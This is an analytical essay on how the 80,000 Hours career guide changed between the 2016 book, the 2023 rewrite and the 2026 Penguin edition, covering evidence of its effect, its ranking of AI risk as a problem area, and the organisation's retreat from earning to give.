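# The 80,000 Hours career guide: how its advice changed from the 2016 book to the 2023 rewrite and after

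## The guide, its editions and what is known of its effect on readers

80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation that researches how people can do good with their careers and publishes the results as free advice. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the entry *80,000 Hours* on the movement's online forum. The present name refers to the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its best-known publication is the career guide, which Todd wrote and self-published as a book in 2016. The organisation set the book aside in 2019, rewrote it in 2023 and revised it again for Penguin in 2026.

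In *80,000 Hours* (2017 printing), Todd recalls that he and his friends at Oxford could find plenty of advice on how to apply for jobs but very little on which job to aim for. Advice on doing good pointed to social work, teaching or corporate social responsibility, and they doubted that these were the best options. He wrote mainly for students and recent graduates in their twenties. He argues that if thinking about a career could make it 1% better, it would be worth spending 1% of the career on that thinking, which is 800 hours, or five months of full-time work.

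### The steps in order

The guide goes from long-term questions to short-term ones. It opens with what makes a job satisfying. Drawing on more than 60 studies, Todd names six ingredients, none of which is income, and advises readers to get good at something that helps other people instead of following a passion. The guide then discusses how much one person can achieve. Next, the reader picks a problem area, meaning a global problem to work on, such as malaria, factory farming or risks from AI, by comparing problems on scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little work already goes into it) and solvability (how easy it is to make progress). The reader then chooses a way of contributing. The four in the 2017 printing are research, advocacy, direct work, and earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job to donate more to effective organisations.

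The rest of the guide is about how to get into a high-impact career. It advises readers to build career capital, Todd's term for whatever puts a person in a better position to have an impact later, such as skills, connections, credentials and savings. It also advises them to look for personal fit, meaning a job in which they are likely to excel, and to find it through small trials more than introspection. It then tells them to write a plan with a first choice, some alternatives and a fallback, apply for jobs, and join a community of people with similar aims.

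This order has barely moved in ten years, although the number of chapters has grown:

| Step | 2017 printing (9 chapters) | 2023 guide (12 parts) | 2026 edition (15 chapters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a job satisfying | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How much one person can do | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Choosing a problem area | 3 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Choosing a way to contribute | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Investing in yourself | 5 | 7, 9 | 7–9 |
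| Finding the right fit | 6 | 8 | 10–11 |
| Decisions and planning | 7 | 10 | 12–13 |
| Getting a job | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Community and contacts | 9 | 12 | 15 |

### Why the book went away and came back

In its announcement of the 2023 guide, 80,000 Hours says it moved the book into the background in 2019 and replaced it with a series of articles called "key ideas". Hilton and 80000_Hours (2023), in *Give feedback on the new 80,000 Hours career guide*, say this happened in 2018. Staff spent much of 2018 writing the new series, so 80,000 Hours probably decided on the change that year and made it in 2019.

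80,000 Hours gave the reason in *Our mistakes*, a page where it listed its errors until early 2023. By 2018 it saw its core audience as talented graduates who wanted above all to have a large social impact, and staff thought the 2016 text was "not at the right level for much of this audience". An appendix to the 2018 annual review describes the person 80,000 Hours most wanted to reach as someone with a quantitative degree from a top-20 university who has become interested in AI safety through the website and now wants advice and introductions. The book's chapter on career capital also no longer matched what staff believed, and some readers were still following its advice.

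The key ideas series had a more serious tone and focused more on impact. Staff expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, but accepted this because they thought the series would suit the readers most likely to change career. Reading time then fell further than they had expected, though they gave no figure in either announcement. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) found that hours spent on the website had risen by about a tenth since 2020, while its other three programmes (the podcast, job board and one-on-one advice) had grown two- to threefold.

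The other reason for going back to the old guide was a user survey. In the survey, people who had changed career were more likely to have found and used that guide, which had stayed online.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the old guide had been available since 2016 and people take years to change career. In the 2018 appendix, 80,000 Hours estimated that readers usually took about a year after joining the newsletter to report any change of plan, and that it took two more years on average before staff counted the change among the most valuable. Someone who switched jobs in 2021 may well have found 80,000 Hours when the guide was still the main thing to read. Readers also chose whether to read the guide, and people already determined to change career probably read more of everything.

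The 2022 survey partly addresses the point about timing. Among respondents who discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022, well after the switch, and then changed course, more than a quarter named the old guide as an influence. But the respondents were not typical visitors. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey through its newsletter and podcast, and wrote directly to former advisees and people already on its list of successes; 61% of respondents had heard of effective altruism before they came across the organisation. The survey banner ran on the homepage, the job board, the podcast page and the key ideas pages, with no mention of the old guide's pages, so its placement should, if anything, have favoured the newer series.

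The survey is decent evidence that committed readers still found the old guide useful, but it doesn't show whether the guide influences more people than the key ideas series. To learn that, 80,000 Hours would have had to send new visitors to one or the other at random.

The rewritten guide went online on 23 May 2023 and was formally launched in September. Hilton and 80000_Hours describe the intended reader as someone aged 18 to 24 who is among the roughly 100,000 young adults in the English-speaking world most likely to have high-impact careers. The new text changed the advice on career capital, covered planning and avoiding harm at greater length, and stated more frankly that the organisation's main concern was existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours kept the key ideas articles as an "advanced series".

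By the September launch, total weekly reading time on the site had risen by about 30% since May. 80,000 Hours (2025), in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, repeats the figure for the first six months and adds that newsletter sign-ups in the month after launch were 212% above the month before, partly because anyone who signed up was offered a free copy. Reading time was also growing for other reasons. Hours on the website rose by 28% from 2022 to 2023, but they had risen by 38% the year before, with no new guide, as the newsletter list grew from about 171,000 people to 279,000. In 2024 they grew by only 3%. The guide probably did bring readers back, but it is unclear how much of the 30% was due to it, and reading time doesn't measure whether people changed careers.

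The Penguin edition, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, came out on 26 May 2026 in the United States and two days later in Britain. Todd, in *I'm publishing a book*, lists three new chapters, on which skills will hold their value as AI advances, the most pressing AI risks, and how to make career decisions. He also added material for people later in their careers, which he says he was less qualified to write a decade earlier. 80,000 Hours (2026) states in its strategy that it now concentrates on dangers from advanced AI, but Bella and 80000_Hours (2026), in *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*, describe the book as still a general introduction that does not presuppose any one cause. They considered a new book about careers in the age of AI, which they thought might sell better but would take four times as long to write. The self-published book reached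 about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hopes for 200,000 within two years. Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page describes the new edition as an instant Sunday Times bestseller.

### How many careers it changed

In the 2017 printing, Todd wrote that over a thousand people that 80,000 Hours knew of had significantly changed their career plans because of its advice. The claim covers all of the organisation's work, including face-to-face advice, and is based on a measure called the plan change. 80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone reported that they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then rated each one at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how likely the shift was to happen anyway and how much good it added.

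According to the yearly counts in the 2018 appendix, 80,000 Hours had recorded about 920 plan changes by the end of 2016, and 867 of them had the lowest rating. Roughly a quarter of the lowest-rated changes were people taking the Giving What We Can pledge to give away a tenth of their income. Others were students switching their main subject, or people with perhaps one chance in ten of making a larger move later. A rating of 100 was for changes such as becoming an AI strategy researcher at a leading institute. The organisation had recorded 21 changes rated 100 or above by the end of 2018, and it attributed about 70% of its impact to changes of that size. The total of a thousand plan changes therefore matters less than whether the accounts of these few large changes are accurate.

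Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy (a major funder of 80,000 Hours, now called Coefficient Giving), followed up with people behind some of the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without the organisation. Some of them said it had played a much smaller role than the review reported. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then reviewed its own records, found that five changes once rated at 100 or more did not meet the stricter standard it had adopted, and described its credulity as the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It had been too ready to believe that people with existing ties to effective altruism would not have made the change without its help. It had also misjudged changes that it only sped up, because it ignored the career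 capital the person would have gained in the meantime.

Cotra asked what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Suppose a physics student moves into a job that does 50 units more good than the old plan. If nothing else would have prompted the move, the website caused all 50. If there was an even chance that a friend in the movement would have prompted it anyway, the expected effect is 25, and a claim of 50 is twice what it should be. Two groups can also claim credit for the same change. If the student needed both the website and a local group, and would have stayed in physics if either had been missing, each can truthfully claim 50, and together they claim 100 for a change worth 50. 80,000 Hours works through a case like this in a footnote to the 2018 appendix and admits that it has found no better rule.

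In actual cases it is at least as hard to say what the guide would have led to alone. Zac Kenton was doing a doctorate in theoretical physics in 2016 when he came across effective altruism in the career guide. He then joined Giving What We Can, got involved in the community and decided to move towards AI safety. After that he worked as a data scientist, with some colleagues who shared his interest, and had an advising session in which 80,000 Hours put him in touch with researchers. By the time of the 2018 review he held a research post in machine learning at Oxford.

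When 80,000 Hours asked people what had mattered most, those with mid-sized changes often named reading, but those with the biggest changes rarely did. Of 39 people with a change rated 10 in 2018, 54% named the online research and 31% named one-on-one advice. Of 13 people with a change rated 100 in 2017 or 2018, two named reading, five named advice and four named a conversation with someone in the community. That sample is tiny, but 80,000 Hours also concluded from its records that almost none of the most valuable changes came about without some contact in person. In an earlier survey by 80,000 Hours (2014), 63 of 206 respondents reported a significant change, and about a third of the changes resulted from online reading alone.

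After Cotra's follow-up, the organisation replaced its points system. 80,000 Hours (2020) counted 11 net new "top plan changes" and 188 smaller ones under the new rules, and concluded that neither 2018 nor 2019 had produced as many changes as 2017, despite a bigger budget. Its leading guess was that rapid growth between 2015 and 2017 had reached a new audience and made the easy gains. The book rose in those same years, which is consistent with it having produced many of those gains. But the numbers were already down in 2018, when the book was still the core of the site, so its removal cannot explain the start of the decline.

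The 2022 user survey found 266 changes in the smaller category. A change counted if someone took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. That threshold is low, since it includes moves that probably would have happened anyway. Staff rated 19 of the 266 as most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive.

Since then, the best counts have been for other programmes. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a position through its job board during 2024, and of 24 placements since 2023 in which its headhunting made some difference. The *Half-year update* of March 2026 adds about 181 job-board placements, based on a survey of 91 employers. For the guide, the 2025 review reports reading time and newsletter sign-ups.

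Outside surveys mostly treat 80,000 Hours as a whole, or at best separate the website from the podcast. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a questionnaire for people in effective altruism, 37.1% of respondents put the website among the largest influences on their ability to do good, against 20.6% for the podcast, while 9.6% named 80,000 Hours as a bad influence on their involvement in the movement. In the 2024 edition, 59% called the organisation important for getting them involved. Excluding respondents whom 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey lowers this to 53%, so the finding is fairly robust. However, the survey does not reach people who read the guide but never joined the movement, and joining a movement is different from changing jobs.

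The *Exploratory Careers Landscape Survey 2020* asked organisers of local effective altruism groups about career advice. They widely agreed that the guide was useful and relevant to their members, but disagreed about 80,000 Hours' other services. This is the opinion of people who hand out the guide, and it fits the pattern in which reading starts a process that other people finish.

The only direct figure for the guide comes from Bella and 80000_Hours, who credit it with "hundreds (if not thousands!)" of plan changes, in a post asking for advance orders of the book. Todd's "thousands" refers to the organisation's advice as a whole. A rough calculation makes hundreds believable. 80,000 Hours recorded 1,772 of the lowest-rated changes from 2016 to 2018, when the guide was its core content. If half came mainly from reading, and half of those would have happened anyway, about 440 remain. Perhaps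 a quarter of these were donation pledges, and the rest of the site also contributed to the total. The guide could have led to thousands only if a great many changes went unrecorded, which is possible, since 80,000 Hours thinks its tracking misses a substantial part of its effect.

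## Choosing a problem: how risks from AI came to the front

In the 2017 printing, Todd argues that most people end up working on whichever social problem first catches their attention. He says these tend to be widely discussed problems, where other people have already taken the best opportunities. He asks readers to compare problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability first, then use their own motivation as a tiebreaker between those that rank near the top.

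### How the scores work

Todd writes that the three factors multiply, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the arithmetic. The aim is to estimate how much good one extra person would do:

good done per extra person = good done by solving the whole problem × share of it solved if effort doubled × proportion by which one person raises the effort

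Suppose a disease takes a million years of healthy life, 1,000 people already work on it, and doubling their effort would prevent a tenth of that loss. One more person raises the effort by a thousandth, so the expected gain is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 healthy years. If the disease took ten times as many years, or only 100 people worked on it, the gain would be 1,000.

Because the quantities vary so widely, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, like the one for earthquakes. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and adding scores does the work of multiplying the quantities behind them. Appendix 9 of the 2017 printing has scores for ten problems, here in the order in which Todd ranks them:

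| Problem | Scale (of 14) | Neglectedness (of 11) | Solvability (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 14 | 11 | 2 | 27 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 13 | 10 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
| Global priorities research | 11 | 11 | 3 | 25 |
| Factory farming | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Nuclear security | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Climate change (extreme risks) | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
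| Land use reform | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| Smoking in the developing world | 11 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Health in poor countries | 13 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

The totals are not in the book, and they don't quite match the ranking: smoking should be above climate change and land use reform.

AI scores seven points higher than health in poor countries, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,000, and five points higher than biosecurity, a factor of about 300. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports the first gap as more than a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in gaps of four points or more and treats gaps of three or less as close calls. By that rule, AI is clearly ahead of both, but biosecurity's two-point lead over health and AI's half-point lead over promoting effective altruism are close calls.

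80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are as large as the scores imply. A very high score may be a sign of a mistake. And because the future is hard to predict, work on a problem that looks unimportant may turn out to be useful.

### The guesses behind AI's first place

Almost all of AI's lead over health comes from neglectedness. AI scores one point higher on scale and three lower on solvability, but nine higher on neglectedness. Todd and his colleagues put spending on AI risk at $1 million to $10 million a year, and health spending in the least developed countries plus India at about $300 billion. Spending is the easiest of the three factors to measure, which counts in favour of the ranking. However, the result depends on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours admits that narrow problems score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health.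 The book compares a small research field with the whole health budget of the poorest countries. Smoking in the developing world, a narrower health problem, scores 7 for neglectedness, while health as a whole scores 2.

Staff also applied the scale unevenly. They put spending on promoting effective altruism and on factory farming in the same bracket, $10 million to $100 million, but scored promoting effective altruism 10 for neglectedness and factory farming 8. That two-point gap represents a tenfold difference, and half a point would have been enough to change which problem ranked first.

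Another objection is to neglectedness itself as a criterion. People usually favour neglected problems because they expect diminishing returns, as early workers pick the easiest tasks. *Against neglectedness*, a post on the effective altruism forum, points out that some problems yield nearly all their value when the last piece of work is finished. The hard parts are as necessary as the easy ones, so every hour of work is worth the same. If making AI safe is such a problem, the small size of the field in 2017 was a weaker argument for joining it than the score made it seem. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can sometimes increase but thinks diminishing returns are the norm across whole problem areas.

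The boldest guess is in AI's scale score. Todd and his colleagues estimated the risk of extinction from AI within 200 years at "in the order of 10%", and thought a research programme could reduce it by at least one percentage point. They call both figures highly uncertain, and the appendix has no working for either. In the framework article a cut of one point earns a scale score of 14, which is what AI got. The ranking therefore depends on the one point that research might remove, and the 10% matters only as a ceiling. With the other scores held fixed, smaller guesses give these results:

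| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | AI's total | Lead over biosecurity | Lead over health in poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 21 | −1 | 1 |

Halving the guess to half a point would have moved AI from first place to just behind promoting effective altruism. But the guess would have to be about 3,000 times too high for AI to rank level with health in poor countries, so AI's place near the top was fairly robust to errors in this number.

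The solvability scores are less reliable. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced its qualitative score with one based on the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and the book's marks out of five appear to be of the older kind. The new scale runs from 0 to 8. As an invented example, suppose that doubling health spending would solve the whole problem, scoring 8, while doubling the few million dollars spent on AI would solve a thousandth of it, scoring 2. AI's lead over health would then drop from seven points to four. Nobody had good figures for this, and the appendix notes that some people doubted whether anyone could usefully work on AI risk yet.

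### What readers of the book were told

80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide*, which describes the 2023 rewrite, states that the earlier printed book "didn't contain anything about which problems we think are most pressing and why". This may give the impression that 80,000 Hours began with global poverty and only later turned to AI.

The 2017 printing of the book ranks problems in its third chapter, with AI first, and gives their scores in Appendix 9. The retypeset version, whose imprint reads "First Printing, 2016" and mentions 15 minor edits, has the same list and scores. In both, Todd adds that by thinking more broadly, one can find bigger problems than poverty that few people talk about.

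The 2023 statement is more accurate about the reasons. The chapter's worked example compares poverty in the United States, where 46.5 million people live on less than $11,000 a year and welfare spending is $900 billion, with poverty in developing countries, where 1.2 billion people live on less than $500 a year and foreign aid is $134 billion. Todd concludes that someone choosing between the two should help the global poor. A few pages later, the chapter lists ten problems, with health in poor countries at the bottom, but gives no argument for the order. The book explains why AI came first only in a two-page entry near the end.

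The chapter does give the example of Niel Bowerman, who campaigned on climate change as a student, moved to global health when he saw evidence that he could achieve more there, and then decided that global catastrophes were more important still. By 2017 he was managing the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied such risks.

AI also did poorly on the book's test of solvability. Todd told readers to look for an intervention that had rigorous evidence behind it or that they could test. If they found neither, they were to choose another problem, unless this one was "exceptionally big and neglected". AI qualified under that exception. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the 2026 online version of the chapter, adds a third possibility, an intervention with a small but realistic chance of a massive effect. Todd compares this to venture capital,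 where one success can pay for nine failures, and points out that insisting on proven methods would rule out all research and advocacy. The correction is sensible, but it makes it harder to reject a problem for lack of evidence.

### The case from future generations

The argument for putting AI at the top of the list depends on the importance of future people. If their lives matter as much as ours, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today, a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy much more than the present generation. Even a small reduction in its probability could be worth more than a large and certain benefit now. The view that protecting future generations should be a leading priority is known as longtermism.

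In the 2017 printing, the idea comes up most plainly in the entry on climate change, where Todd tells readers that they are more likely to rank extreme warming highly if they think we have obligations to people not yet born. 80,000 Hours is more direct in the framework article, where it says that it takes a longtermist perspective and so judges scale by which issues matter most for future generations. It also connects this perspective with neglectedness, since someone who values future people many times more than society does should expect to find good opportunities that others have left untouched. Readers with other values can use the same method with a different measure of scale.

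80,000 Hours' *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) advises readers to choose a pressing problem and adds that the present generation may see transformative technologies that create existential risks, which existing institutions are doing little about. The 2017 chapter did not make that claim.

Meanwhile, people close to the organisation had come to think it favoured AI more strongly than the book suggested. In early 2020 Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community about the organisation's views, then asked staff what they actually thought. The members thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, two to five times more highly than staff reported. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go into AI as it actually did. The poll was small and compared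 AI only with other longtermist priorities, not with causes such as malaria.

80,000 Hours responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers and a podcast episode critical of the focus on AI. It decided not to say bluntly that most people in effective altruism should not work on AI, because an earlier blunt article about earning to give had given readers a much stronger message than it intended. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), Todd complains that people focus too much on the rankings, which he meant as a way to come up with ideas. By July 2022 the organisation thought it had overcorrected. A note on its page of mistakes says its recent content had more likely understated how much priority it gave AI.

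The 2023 guide updated the printed text to match the organisation's views. Its new chapter on pressing problems lists the problems and explains how those views evolved and why the organisation now focuses on existential risk.

The ranking still depends heavily on judgement. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, another forum post, quotes the organisation's description of its process, which includes regular surveys of experts and of "generalist advisors who share our values". Surveying these people is a reasonable way to catch factual errors, but it is a poor test of longtermism because 80,000 Hours chose the generalist advisers partly because they share its values.

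### The 2025 shift to artificial general intelligence

80,000 Hours made Niel Bowerman, the former climate campaigner, its chief executive in January 2024. On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. He thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were settled.

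AI kept the top ranking it had held since 2016, but 80,000 Hours changed how it treated the problems ranked below it. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it set a higher bar for listing such jobs. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with the Penguin book, partly because the book was nearly finished. Work on engineered pandemics still fell within its focus where it would help the world through the arrival of AGI.

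Many of the replies to the 80,000 Hours forum post came from people who shared its concern about AI. One commenter, zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, argued that an organisation that attracts people who have a general wish to do good should not commit entirely to one cause. Another wanted a separate organisation for AI, so that 80,000 Hours could keep using its well-known name to serve people with other priorities. An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice.

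Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours answered that starting a new organisation would take a lot of time when the shift was urgent, and that being impartial between causes means putting the most pressing ones first. Staff conceded that the change might shrink their audience, but thought it worthwhile because it let them tell readers what they believed. Some critics of the narrowing also valued this openness. A commenter in *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* preferred the "blatant" honesty of the announcement to introductions that cover many causes while steering people towards AI. Koehler later responded to the charge that 80,000 Hours was treating the analysis of causes as finished, writing that people and organisations always have to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good.

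zdgroff's other objection was that putting existential risk first requires longtermism, perhaps in a fanatical form in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs any ordinary benefit. Several people replied that nobody needs a theory about future generations to mind being killed by AI. That is true, but it only shows that the risk matters. The dispute was about whether an extra dollar or year of work does more good there than in global health or animal welfare. A member of staff took a middle position: the risks are high enough to make AI a priority without fanaticism, though one may have to care to some extent about future people.

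The 2017 scores allow a rough test of whether AI's high ranking depended on longtermism. If only the 7.5 billion people then alive count, and each had 40 more years to live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 3 billion years of life. This estimate is generous, since Todd spread the risk over 200 years. The framework article treats the same cut as equal to saving a billion healthy years every year. If that health gain would last for 30 years, leaving out future people lowers AI's scale score by two points and shrinks its lead over health in poor countries from seven points to five. AI would still be ahead because so few people worked on it. With the harsher solvability scores tried above, though, its lead is only two points, which is a close call. Longtermism was therefore not essential to ranking AI highly in 2017, but without it the case depended much more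 on whether research could reduce the risk at all.

Forecasts were the other weak point. A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if, for example, AI models failed a named benchmark by 2030. The announcement promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but named no threshold. In January 2026 the organisation edited *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), replacing AGI "by 2030" with "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above one half. It kept the strategy. A delay of a few years barely weakens the case for working on AI, but it does weaken the case for quickly dropping everything else, and an advance commitment would have been useful for that decision.

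### AI in the 2026 edition

Todd wrote a separate chapter on the most pressing AI risks for the Penguin edition. In 2017 AI was a single entry, and the recommended work was mainly technical research to keep a machine's goals in line with human intentions. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) shortly before publication, Todd said he still considered loss of control over AI probably the most important and neglected risk. But he compared the coming change to an Industrial Revolution ten times as fast, and added other dangers, such as a single company or government gaining extreme power, and engineered pandemics arriving sooner because AI speeds up science. He also mentioned less developed questions, including whether AI systems could be sentient. The 80,000 Hours website now has separate profiles on AI misuse, power concentration, the gradual disempowerment of people and the moral status of digital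 minds.

The broader definition brings in people without technical training, since a problem like concentrated power needs social scientists and lawyers. It also makes comparison harder, because a score for "AI" now covers problems that differ in size and in how many people work on them. The organisation's own warning about broad and narrow definitions implies that each of these problems should have its own score.

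Todd also plans for three timelines, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He told Qureshi that forecasters with good records put the chance of AI research becoming automated in 2026 at about 10%, and that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put it at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd thinks that once this happens, five years of progress might take one. He does not tell everyone to plan around the shortest timeline, because people's best timing differs. A senior official may do best to use their influence now, while a new graduate may have much more to offer in ten years, if the timeline is that long. The timeline also affects which skills are worth learning.

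When he announced the book, Todd wrote that the original had pointed people to AI risk and pandemic prevention, "which aged well". That is fair as a judgement about where attention was lacking. AI was first on the list when Todd and his colleagues thought the world spent less than $10 million a year on its risks, and biosecurity was on it before Covid-19. But biosecurity was fifth, below factory farming, and the chapter argued mainly for helping the global poor. Todd's evidence is that people who followed the advice now hold leading positions in those fields. This shows that it was a good time to enter them, but it leaves out those who tried and failed, and it doesn't show whether the work of those who succeeded has reduced the risk of extinction at all.

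The early advice also needs adjusting for someone choosing now. Each tenfold rise in spending on a problem lowers its neglectedness score by two points. At $1 billion a year, with the other 2017 scores unchanged, AI would drop to about 22, level with biosecurity. Anyone still ranking it first would have to argue that the danger is greater than Todd thought in 2017, or that work on it is now more likely to succeed.

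## Choosing how to contribute: the reduced place of earning to give

After choosing a problem, the reader has to decide how to help solve it. In the 2017 printing, Todd observes that graduates who want to do good tend to think of jobs such as medicine and teaching, where they can directly help only a limited number of people. He describes four broader approaches, beginning with earning to give. Advocacy means promoting solutions, whether as a politician, a journalist or a spare-time campaigner. Research means finding new solutions. Direct work means joining or founding an organisation that tackles the problem itself.

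His case for earning to give is that many effective organisations can easily find keen staff but have no money to pay them. Someone suited to a well-paid job can therefore do a lot by funding others, and can redirect the money when priorities change.

### The engineer and the two chief executives

Todd's main example is Jeff, a research technician from Boston who retrained as a software engineer and got a job at Google. A Google engineer on $250,000 who gives away half donates $125,000 a year. The chief executive of a non-profit earns about $65,000, so the donation covers nearly two such salaries. The engineer still has $125,000 to live on, almost twice what he would have earned running a non-profit. Todd concludes that Jeff and his wife Julia probably did more good this way than they could have by working for a non-profit.

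The calculation leaves out tax and the other costs of employing someone, and its result depends on the kind of non-profit. A footnote in the 2026 online version of the chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, cites a 2012 salary survey in which the median chief executive earned between $50,000 and $75,000. But nearly half of the large organisations in that survey paid their chief executives more than $150,000, which is more than Jeff's whole donation.

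Above all, the calculation assumes that good organisations lack money rather than people. $125,000 can fund two chief executives only if two good candidates are waiting for funding. If a charity would rather lose $300,000 a year in donations than its chief executive, someone who could do that job equally well would help more by taking it than by donating $125,000. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, a separate article revised after 2022, concedes that there may have been no good chief executives in Jeff's areas of interest who needed funding. It recommends that someone who could give, for example, $30,000 a year ask organisations whether they would prefer the money or the work.

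In 2017 Todd thought earning to give was worth considering for people who were a good fit for a higher-paid job, who wanted to build skills in one for later use while staying engaged with doing good, or who were very unsure which problems mattered most. He had worried that donors would pick up their colleagues' spending habits and stop giving, but wrote that nobody he knew of had simply dropped their plans. He credited this to public pledges and the company of other donors. The evidence was early, because 80,000 Hours had introduced the idea only in 2011 and many of the donors were still young.

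He advised against jobs that do "a lot of harm", but thought most people earning to give worked in neutral or slightly beneficial fields, such as technology, medicine and consulting. He added that a conscientious person who replaces someone indifferent to the harm they cause may well make the world better.

Todd also denied that earning to give was the organisation's top recommendation, and he thought advocacy was typically better. A donor who persuades one friend to give the same amount doubles the good done, and far fewer people compete to spread neglected ideas than to earn money.

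### A retreat that began before the book

In July 2015, the year before the book came out, 80,000 Hours published a straw poll asking four of its team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, with Todd giving the highest figure. In the post, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had once thought a large proportion should do so. It had also led with earning to give in its early marketing, and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to write only about that.

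80,000 Hours admits on its mistakes page that it let itself become "too closely associated with earning to give". This became obvious at a conference in August 2014, where many people who supposedly knew it best saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. 80,000 Hours believes the association put off others who would have been interested in its advice.

A month after the poll, Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give…* (the title uses his earlier surname), proposed that 50% of the effective altruism movement, and perhaps as much as 80%, should earn to give. He estimated that employing someone cost about $50,000 a year, so 15 donors supporting 85 workers would each have to give roughly $280,000 a year. The average gift from people earning to give was $16,500 in the latest survey available to him. He also pointed out that some charities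 can use millions of dollars with very few staff. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, had two full-time employees and could use about $5 million more.

However, staff at 80,000 Hours did not expect individual donors to support the other 85%. Most of the alternatives they listed were in politics, research and business, where someone else usually pays the salary. They also expected Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, to spend most of its money over the next 30 to 40 years. And the poll was about graduates with an unusually wide choice of careers, so the figure for the whole movement could be higher. The main disagreement was over how much of the need for funding the foundation could meet. 80,000 Hours accepted that anyone who thought cash transfers to the very poor were among the best ways to help should want more than 10% of people earning to give.

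### Replaceability and the shortage of skilled people

The early case for earning to give also drew on an argument about replaceability, which 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) sets out and corrects. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have done much of the same work. Very few people give away 30% of their income, so without a donor who does, the charity would probably not have had that money. By this reasoning, direct work does less good than it seems to, while donations keep most of their value.

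The mistake was to treat making less difference as making almost none. Some readers concluded that they would achieve little at a good charity, because someone else would otherwise take the job. Others used the same argument to excuse harmful jobs.

Suppose the person hired for a job does 100 units of good and the runner-up would have done 80. If the charity would otherwise have hired the runner-up, the person hired seems to add only 20. If there was an even chance that the charity would have left the post empty, the expected gain is 60 (half of 100 plus half of 20). If the runner-up, once turned down, also does 30 units of good at another organisation, the gain rises to 75 (half of 100 plus half of 50).

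80,000 Hours apologised for its early simplifications, which it feared had led people to turn down valuable jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours. It still thought the argument gave relatively weak support to earning to give. It also pointed out that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway. Todd's remark in the book about replacing an indifferent colleague suggests that the old argument had not entirely disappeared.

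Staff were also increasingly convinced that the top problems were short of people. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) calls a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a certain skill produces much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. The engineer example assumes the opposite. In AI safety research, two institutes had raised large grants but might be unable to fill their posts. When 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much yearly funding one outstanding researcher was worth to them, the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. Factory farming was the main exception, because its charities had plenty of volunteers but too little money to hire them.

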